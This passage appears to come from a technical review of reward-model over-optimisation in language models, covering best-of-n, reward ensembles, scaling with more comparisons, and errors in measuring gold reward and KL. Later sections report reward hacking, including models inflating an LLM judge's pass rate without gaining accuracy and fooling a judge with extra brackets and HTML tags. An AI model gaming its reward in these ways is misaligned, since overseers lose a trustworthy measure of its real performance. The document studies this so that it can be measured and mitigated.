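They also derive a condition for when the gold reward peaks in soft best-of-n, which picks one of n answers at random but gives exponentially more weight to higher proxy rewards. Increasing this weighting raises the gold reward as long as gold and proxy rewards are positively correlated among the answers the system currently gives. The gold reward peaks when that correlation reaches zero. If the reweighting covers all possible answers, independent bell-shaped noise never changes the correlation, so the gold reward never peaks.

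Proxy errors in a small share of answers can be enough to make gold reward fall. Khalaf and colleagues generated 60,000 answers to one prompt and made the proxy equal to the gold reward except among the highest-scoring answers, where a higher proxy reward meant a lower gold reward. Even when this affected only the top 5% of answers, a well-tuned soft best-of-n achieved about 10% more gold reward than ordinary best-of-n from about n = 50. Ordinary best-of-n becomes more likely to select one of these answers as n grows, with the chance rising from 40% at n = 10 to 92% at n = 50.

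Khalaf and colleagues go too far when they state as a theorem that the four shapes are the only ones possible for any bounded, non-negative gold reward. For a counterexample, suppose that when all possible answers are ranked by proxy reward, the bottom half are worthless, those between the 50th and 99th percentiles are good, those between the 99th and 99.99th are worthless, and the top 0.01% are good.

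| n | Chance that best-of-n picks a good answer |
|---|---|
| 1 | 49% |
| 10 | 90% |
| 100 | 38% |
| 1,000 | 10% |
| 10,000 | 63% |
| 100,000 | 100% |

The gold reward rises, falls and rises again. For best-of-n, the four shapes are the only possibilities if the average gold reward changes direction at most once as the proxy reward increases. Without that condition, the gold reward may rise again after a measured fall, or fall after a measured rise. The formulas of Gao and colleagues describe the range they tested, but the curve may have a different shape outside it.

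### More comparisons and changed labels

If proxies make mistakes because they have too little data, more comparisons should raise the peak. Aouad and colleagues derived a limit on how much this can help. Their model treats the gold rewards of different answers as independent draws from a bell curve with standard deviation σ. If M is the number of comparisons and K the KL budget, then

gold gain ≤ σ√(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}),

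where p is the chance that an answer in the training data is also a possible answer to a new prompt.

The comparisons cover at most 2M answers, of which about 2pM are relevant on average. Even someone who knew the exact gold reward of all the relevant answers could do no better than choose the best one. The highest of many draws from a bell curve grows only as the square root of the logarithm of the number of draws. With p = 1 and a large KL budget, increasing M from 600 to 300,000 raises the limit from 3.77σ to 5.16σ, a gain of only 37% from 500 times as many comparisons.

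The same upper limit applies when some labels are wrong. Random mistakes can keep a proxy further below the limit, but with enough comparisons they average out. In the mathematical construction, each answer takes part in many comparisons, so its share of wins becomes a reliable guide to its quality even though individual results are noisy.

To test how the peak depends on M, Aouad and colleagues used a public 70-billion-parameter reward model as the gold standard and trained proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. They trained the proxies on 600 to 300,000 comparisons and measured best-of-n on 128 new prompts with 8,192 answers each. For the noisy runs, they drew each label at random, with probabilities that depended on the difference between the two answers' gold rewards. This changed 33.6% of the labels, and a label was most likely to change when the two answers were close in quality.

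They then fitted each curve's highest gold reward as a constant plus a multiple of some function of M. The table gives each function's R², the share of the variation it explains, for three of the best-of-n experiments.

| Proxy and labels | √log M | log M | √M | M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion parameters, exact labels | 0.992 | 0.990 | 0.803 | 0.571 |
| 0.6 billion parameters, 33.6% changed | 0.951 | 0.954 | 0.775 | 0.537 |
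| 1.7 billion parameters, 33.6% changed | 0.963 | 0.957 | 0.743 | 0.511 |

Returns to extra comparisons clearly diminish on a linear scale, with or without wrong labels, so randomly changed labels can't be the only reason for the flattening. The data support the exact square-root formula much less strongly. For the smallest proxy, log M fits almost as well as the square root with exact labels and slightly better with noisy ones. For the two larger proxies with exact labels, the square-root formula predicted significantly better, though the differences in fit were small.

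The two functions are hard to tell apart because √log M is nearly a straight-line function of log M in this range. With their endpoints matched, they differ by at most about 4% of the total rise. Their forecasts differ more. Increasing M by another factor of 500, to 150 million, would repeat the earlier gain in full under log M but only 77% of it under √log M.

The bound also doesn't explain why the gold reward falls. It only limits how high the curve can go, so the curve could level off or peak and then collapse without violating it.

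### Combining several reward models

Averaging repeated measurements reduces random error, so averaging several proxies should do the same. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) trained groups of five reward models on the same comparisons. The models differed only in the random starting values of their final layer and the order of their training data. The gold standard was a 7-billion-parameter reward model trained on human preferences. The researchers ran their main experiments both with correct labels and with 25% of the labels reversed, because people often disagree about which answer is better.

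They combined the five scores by taking the mean, the lowest score, or the mean minus a penalty for disagreement. Suppose one answer scores 3 from every model, and another scores 2 from four models and 10 from the fifth. Under the mean, the second answer wins by 3.6 to 3 because one model is badly wrong. Under either of the other two rules, the first answer wins.

The researchers tested best-of-n up to n = 12,500, using proxies with 44 million parameters. With correct labels, all three methods avoided over-optimisation and improved the final gold reward by up to about 30% over the average single proxy. With 25% of the labels reversed, the improvement was up to about 75%. Taking the lowest score or penalising disagreement still kept the gold reward from falling, but using the mean did not.

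Independent noise could account for an improvement of this size. If each proxy's error variance equals the gold variance, averaging five proxies cuts the error variance to a fifth and raises λ from 0.5 to 0.83. The gold gain rises from 71% to 91% of what a perfect proxy would deliver, an improvement of 29%. The close match with the experiment is partly luck, because nobody measured the error variance, and the five models shared their data and much of their training. Where optimising against a single proxy had already begun to lower the gold score, some of the improvement also came from avoiding that decline.

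The fall under the mean rule shows that random labelling mistakes can contribute to a peak, although independent bell-shaped noise in the scores can't. Each reward model made five passes over the same labels, so it could probably learn some of the mistakes as if they were real preferences and then repeat them on similar answers. The resulting errors depend on the answer even though the original mistakes were random.

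Disagreement within the group also grew during optimisation. When Coste and colleagues used reinforcement learning to maximise the mean score, the variance between the five models almost tripled with correct labels. With noisy labels, it started much higher and still grew about two and a half times. Penalising disagreement limited that growth to about 20%. We would expect disagreement to grow if the proxies become less reliable away from their training data, although optimisation also selects for answers that one of the five models overrates.

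In reinforcement learning, the two cautious rules reduced over-optimisation, but eliminated it only when combined with a small KL penalty. A single proxy needed a penalty 20 times as large, which noticeably reduced the gold reward. A cautious rule can only detect errors that the models score differently. If all five learn from the same data that longer answers are better, they will give a bad long answer the same high score, and neither taking the lowest score nor penalising disagreement will reveal the mistake.

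## Errors in measuring true reward, its baseline and optimisation pressure

Developers can plot a misleading curve even when they know exactly how their proxy goes wrong. Each point depends on the gold reward after optimisation, the gold reward at the start, and d, so an error in any of these can create or hide a peak.

### A false peak from a wrong baseline

Suppose the true gold reward is 1, 2 and 3 points above its starting value at d = 1, 2 and 3. If researchers measure the starting value 0.3 too low, the gains appear to be 1.3, 2.3 and 3.3. These points lie on a straight line, but the line no longer passes through zero. Gao and colleagues' best-of-n formula, d(α − βd), always passes through zero, so the closest fit rises too steeply at first and then bends. Least squares gives α ≈ 1.33 and β ≈ 0.079, which puts a false peak near d = 8.4. Researchers couldn't check this peak with best-of-n,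 because reaching it would take more than 10³¹ answers.

Measuring the starting reward too high can hide a real peak. If the true curve had α = 1.33 and β = 0.079, for example, an error of 0.3 would make the fitted curve a straight line.

The distortion is worse when the data cover a shorter range. If the researchers had measured only at d = 0.5, 1 and 1.5, the same error of 0.3 would put the false peak at d = 2.6, close enough to the data to look credible.

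Adding a free intercept c to the formula, giving c + αd − βd², removes the problem, and the fit becomes c = 0.3, α = 1 and β = 0. But with only three points, the intercept makes the estimate of β almost three times as uncertain and leaves no spare data to test the formula. Measuring the baseline precisely is better where possible. Aouad and colleagues calculated each prompt's baseline from all 8,192 of its answers. If the scores of a prompt's answers have a standard deviation of one unit, the sampling error of the average baseline over 128 prompts is about 0.001, compared with 0.09 for one answer per prompt.

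An observed decline is more reliable evidence than an extrapolated one. If the gold reward falls from 5 at d = 4 to 4 at d = 6, an error in the baseline doesn't change the size of the drop, because researchers subtract the same baseline from both values. An extrapolated peak depends on the baseline, the choice of formula, and anything else that bends the fitted part of the curve.

### Using one rating twice

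If developers choose the answers that one person rated highest and then report those same ratings as the outcome, they count the errors that raised those ratings as real quality. With independent, normally distributed noise, the true gain is λ times the gain in ratings, so at λ = 0.5 the developers report twice the true gain. They also can't detect a decline in true quality, because selecting harder on a rating always raises the average of that rating.

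Partial overlap is easier to miss. If the outcome is the average of three people's ratings, and one of those ratings guided the selection, the reported gain is (1 + 2λ)/3 of the gain in that rating. At λ = 0.5 this is 0.67 instead of 0.50, which is a third too high. Leaving that rater out of the average fixes this. Independent noise in the other ratings then adds scatter but no bias.

Leaving one rater out doesn't help if the raters make the same mistakes. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which GPT-4.1 Nano both provided the preferences for training the reward model and judged the final answers. The final judgements were new, so they didn't reuse the random errors in the training data. But if GPT-4.1 Nano favours a confident tone regardless of quality, the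 reward model can learn to favour it too, and GPT-4.1 Nano will then rate the more confident answers as better.

### Choosing the highest point on a noisy curve

Researchers estimate the peak gold reward from the highest point on the measured curve, which, like record benchmark scores, tends to be too high.

Noise can also make a plateau look like a decline. Suppose the gold reward is level over the last five points of a curve, and each measurement has an independent error with a standard deviation of 0.05. Noise alone then puts the highest measurement an average of 0.058 above the true value and 0.073 above the mean of the other four. Four times in five, the highest measurement isn't the last one, so the curve seems to peak and then fall.

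The bias in Aouad and colleagues' peak gains is probably small. They calculated the results for every n from the same pools of answers, so neighbouring points have similar errors. If the errors in the five-point example had a correlation of 0.9, the excess would shrink from 0.058 to 0.018. A similar excess at every number of comparisons would also leave the shape of their scaling law unchanged.

Researchers can remove the bias by choosing n on half of the prompts and measuring the gold reward at that n on the other half, then swapping the halves and averaging the two results. They can measure a decline the same way, by locating the peak on one half and measuring the drop from there to the largest n on the other. The estimated peak reward will be slightly too low on average, because the noisy choice of n sometimes misses the true peak.

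### Treating the KL formula as exact

Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that the standard KL formula for best-of-n, log n − (n − 1)/n, is always an upper bound on the true KL divergence. Earlier papers had treated the formula as exact.

In their simplest example, a model gives two answers equally often, and one is better. Best-of-n can at most go from giving the better answer half the time to giving it every time, so the KL can't exceed log 2, or 0.69. The formula gives 1.40 at n = 10 and 5.91 at n = 1,000, and keeps growing with n.

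If the original model gives the top-scoring answer with probability ε, the KL levels off at log(1/ε) once best-of-n nearly always selects that answer. In Wahi's five-answer example, ε is 0.005, so the limit is 5.30, and the exact KL reaches it by n = 4,096.

The formula is accurate when the n draws are unlikely to include the same answer twice. Beirami and colleagues show that if no answer has a probability above δ, the formula is too high by at most 2n(n − 1)δ. If δ is one in a billion, the error at n = 1,000 is at most 0.002. At n = 60,000, the largest value Gao and colleagues tested, the bound is 7.2, too loose to be useful. The actual error could still be tiny, because many answers of a few sentences are far rarer than one in a billion. The formula is least reliable for short answers, such as yes or no, and for models that nearly always give the same reply.

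As a replacement, Beirami and colleagues propose an estimate based on the probability ε that the original model gave to the winning answer:

KL estimate = q × [log n + (n − 1) log(1 − ε) − (n − 1)/n] + (1 − q) × log((1 − q)/ε)

where q = (1 − ε)^n is the chance that n draws all miss that answer. Researchers average the estimate over many winning answers. For very rare answers, q is close to 1 and the estimate approaches the standard formula. For common ones, q is close to 0 and it approaches log(1/ε). In the two-answer example at n = 10, it gives 0.687, and the exact value is 0.685. The estimate never exceeds the standard formula. Beirami and colleagues conjecture that its average is never below the true KL, which held in tens of thousands of random numerical tests, but they have no proof.

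An error in KL shifts points along the horizontal axis without changing their order, so any fall in gold reward between n = 100 and n = 1,000 would still appear. The error can change the curve's bend and the position of its peak. It can also make best-of-n look less efficient than reinforcement learning, because researchers usually estimate KL for reinforcement learning from the model's probabilities rather than from this formula.

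Those estimates can be misleading too. *Better Call Reward* lists a KL of 0.00093 at training step 15 and 0.00725 at step 45, while accuracy on the legal questions drops by 17 percentage points between those steps. By Pinsker's inequality, the probability of any outcome can change by at most √(KL/2). Accuracy could therefore differ from its original value by at most about 2 points at step 15 and 6 points at step 45, so it could fall by at most about 8 points between them.

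Chance may have exaggerated the drop, and each KL figure comes from a single training batch. But the most likely explanation is that the figures are averages per token, which many training programs record, instead of totals per answer. The answers averaged 136 tokens early in training, so a KL of 0.00725 per token would be about 1 per answer. The value of d at step 45 would then be about 1 instead of 0.09 on the scale used for best-of-n.

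### Forecasting human gains from repeated ratings

Repeated human ratings can help to predict a curve before anyone optimises against the proxy. Choi, Nam and Lee (2026), in *Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings*, consider a gentler form of optimisation than best-of-n. They start with a fixed set of items and multiply each item's weight by e^(t × proxy score), where raising t from zero shifts more weight to items with high scores. For small shifts, they prove that

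gain in gold reward ≈ Ad + Bd².

This has the same shape as the best-of-n formula, with A in place of α and B in place of −β. But A and B come from the ratings themselves, not from a fit to the optimisation curve. If J is an item's gold rating minus the average gold rating, and Z is its proxy score in standard deviations from the average, then

A = √2 × average of JZ

B = average of JZ² − ⅔ × (average of JZ) × (average of Z³).

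A measures how strongly the gold rating rises with the proxy score. The first part of B is negative when items at the two extremes of the proxy are worse than average. The second part corrects for a lopsided proxy, because the same reweighting produces a larger KL when a few scores are very high. B is zero for independent bell-shaped noise, which agrees with the nearly straight lines that such noise produced under best-of-n.

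Two proxies can have the same correlation with quality but different values of B. In an invented example, a proxy puts a third of the items in each of three equally spaced groups.

| Gold rating in the low, middle and high groups | A | B | Forecast gain at KL = 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 1 | 0.58 | −0.17 | 0.166 |
| 0, 0.5, 1 | 0.58 | 0 | 0.183 |
| 0, 0, 1 | 0.58 | 0.17 | 0.199 |

The proxy in the first row can identify bad items but can't distinguish the middle group from the high one, so its gains shrink soonest. The gold rating has no peak. It rises until d = 1.05, where all the weight is on the high group and the reweighting can't go any further. Extending the proxy's forecast would put a peak at d = 1.73, so an extrapolated peak can be false even if every rating is exact.

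Choi and colleagues tested their forecasts on existing human ratings of summaries, machine translations and short stories. They used one rater's scores as the proxy and the other raters' scores as the gold standard, so the two didn't share random noise. A fourth test used GPT-4o's scores for the summaries as the proxy. The researchers calculated A and B from a random 30% of the items, forecast the gain on the other 70%, and repeated this with 50 random splits for each combination of proxy and gold standard. The table shows the average size of the forecast errors at KL = 0.10. The rating scales differ, so the figures are comparable only within a row.

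| Items and proxy | Actual gain | Error with A and B | Error with A only | Error with reliability only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, human | 0.215 | 0.017 | 0.031 | 0.088 |
| Summaries, GPT-4o | 0.068 | 0.012 | 0.017 | 0.151 |
| Translations, human | 0.852 | 0.085 | 0.130 | 0.623 |
| Stories, human | 0.333 | 0.015 | 0.016 | 0.021 |

The reliability-only forecast assumes that the proxy's errors are unrelated to quality and that all variation in the gold ratings is real. For GPT-4o, the forecast's average error was more than twice the gain it was meant to predict. Including B improved the forecasts in all four tests, though barely for stories. A curve fitted directly to the reweighted 30% sample did about as well, so A and B are useful mainly because they help explain the curve's shape.

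B is much harder to estimate than A. Independent noise in the gold ratings doesn't bias either one, but the scatter it causes can easily hide a small bend. For the summaries, adding a second expert rating reduced the mean absolute error of B by 31%, from 0.0618 to 0.0428. If rating noise were the only source of error, averaging two equally noisy ratings would reduce the error by 29%, so rating noise probably caused much of it.

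Choi and colleagues also added noise to the ratings. Once the noise's standard deviation equalled that of the expert ratings, including B no longer improved the forecast. For ratings from crowd workers, half that amount was enough. Errors in the proxy can be even more harmful. When the researchers made 1% of the proxy scores for stories extremely high, the new estimates of B had almost no correlation with the original ones (−0.11).

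The sign of B agreed with the held-out items in 89% to 97% of the splits, depending on the dataset. But 25% to 53% of the confidence intervals for B included zero. A researcher with one such sample often could not show that the curve bends, let alone that it will eventually fall.

The tests also cover a very narrow range, up to KL = 0.10, or d = 0.32. Choosing the better of just two answers gives a KL of 0.19 if there are no ties. Of the 2,101 best-of-n results that Choi and colleagues examined, only four fell inside the range, and all four came from data in which 85% to 89% of the items tied for the highest proxy score. If 85% of the items share the top score, even the strongest selection can't raise the KL above 0.16. A negative B in this range means that gains are starting to shrink, and Choi and colleagues caution against reading it as a forecast of decline.

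### Declines under exact checks

If a question has a definite answer, researchers can check the model's answer against a key, which removes most of the uncertainty about the gold reward. The early drop in *Better Call Reward*, from 0.50 to 0.33 on 84 questions, is still weak evidence, because it is only about 2.2 standard errors if we treat the checkpoints as separate samples. The model's word choice was also partly random, so some answers would have changed in a repeat test.

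The later comparison is much stronger evidence, with 141 losses and 4 gains on 320 questions. If losses and gains were equally likely, the chance of a result this lopsided would be less than one in 10³⁵. Accuracy fell on all 16 types of legal task. But all these results come from one training run, so they don't establish how often such a collapse would happen.

The exact check also doesn't establish that the model got worse at legal reasoning. The proxy rewarded citations, legal jargon and length, and the model's answers grew until they filled the 256-token limit. The share that ended with a properly formatted "yes" or "no" fell from 90.0% to 10.9%, which accounts for the whole drop in accuracy. The trained model got 66% right among the roughly 35 questions it answered, compared with 56% before training, but that is too few answers to show whether its reasoning improved or got worse.

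The model may have learned to avoid committing to an answer, or the limit may have cut off answers it was about to give. Testing it with a higher limit would help distinguish these explanations. If the answers reappeared, the collapse in measured reasoning would be partly an artefact of the limit. But anyone using the model with the original limit would still get far fewer usable answers.

Two studies of grade-school mathematics used exact checks to test what happens when the reward comes from an LLM judge. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) had a model grade its own answers without seeing the correct ones, then trained it to prefer the answers it had accepted. Over three runs, the judge's pass rate on 1,319 test questions rose from 72% to 94%, while the share of correct answers stayed at about 20%. When Zhou used the same training method but rewarded correct answers, accuracy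 rose by about 3 points and the judge's pass rate didn't inflate, so the inflation came from optimising against the judge.

A different judge would not have revealed the problem. The table shows the pass rates implied by the judges' error rates in one run.

| Grader | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Exact check | 21% | 20% |
| Qwen3-4B, which provided the reward | 72% | 92% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 54% | 58% |
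| Gemma-3-12B | 81% | 93% |
| All three judges must accept | 50% | 57% |

Every judge, including the panel of three, would have reported progress although accuracy hadn't improved. The judges shared mistakes again, even though they came from three different companies. On a smaller test, requiring the judge to write down its own solution before assessing the answer reduced the share of wrong answers it accepted to 1.2%, compared with 71.9% when the prompt merely told it to recompute the answer. This remedy needs a judge that can solve the problems itself. In a similar test on computer code, it made the weakest judge slightly worse.

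Zhou deliberately kept accuracy low by suppressing the model's reasoning. The gap between a judge's pass rate and true accuracy can't exceed the share of wrong answers, so a model that gets 90% right can have a gap of at most 10 points. When Zhou let a model reason, it started at 84% accuracy and the gap after training was only 9 points. The main experiment is strong evidence that a judge's pass rate can hide a plateau in true accuracy, but true accuracy didn't decline in that experiment.

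Ackermann and colleagues did find one. They trained two Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, and rewarded them with scores from a judge that was given the correct answer. Without any restraint on training, the smaller model's judge score rose steeply while its accuracy peaked early and then fell. The model had learned to fool the judge with extra brackets and HTML tags. The table shows accuracy on test questions at the end of training.

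| Training | 0.5 billion parameters | 1.5 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.0% | 37.5% |
| Judge's score, no restraint | 20.7% | 1.9% |
| Judge's score with a KL penalty | 24.2% | 55.5% |
| Judge's score with gradient regularisation | 41.0% | 67.8% |
| Exact check, no restraint | 52.1% | 72.9% |

Gradient regularisation steers training away from solutions where a small change to the model would sharply change its reward. Both this method and the KL penalty prevented the larger model's collapse. The fall from 37.5% to 1.9% is far too large to be chance variation in the test questions, although Ackermann and colleagues trained the larger model only once with each method. Some of the fall could again be because the model didn't present its answers in the required form.

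The smaller model finished above its starting accuracy, so comparing only its first and last scores would have missed its decline. Its starting score may also be a poor baseline. Training with exact rewards raised that score from 3.0% to 52.1%, probably in part because the model learned the required answer format. If the model could already solve many more than 3% of the problems, the gain to 20.7% overstates its improvement in mathematics and could even hide a loss.

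### Curves without human ratings

Exact checks don't work for most open-ended answers, and the best-known over-optimisation curves are for answers of this kind. Gao and colleagues, Coste and colleagues, and Aouad and colleagues all used a reward model as the gold standard and did not re-measure their curves with human ratings. Aouad and colleagues leave that test to future work. Ackermann and colleagues' summarisation curves also depend on a reward model, which has 8 billion parameters.

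Choi and colleagues use human ratings in their forecasts, but even they relied on a second reward model when they tested an actual training run. That model's score, the gold reward, rose only about half as much as it did under ideal reweighting at the same KL (0.021 instead of 0.042). It is unknown whether human raters would have found the same shortfall.

Using human ratings instead of a gold model could move the peak in either direction. If the gold model shares some of the proxy's mistakes, human-rated quality would peak earlier and fall further. If the gold model gives low scores to unusual answers that people would like, the real decline would be smaller or start later.

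Measuring a whole curve with human labels is expensive, but testing for a decline requires only two points. For many different prompts, researchers could show people one answer from the apparent peak and one from the far end of the curve, and ask which is better. If people truly preferred the later answer 45% of the time, about 780 comparisons would give an 80% chance of detecting the decline.
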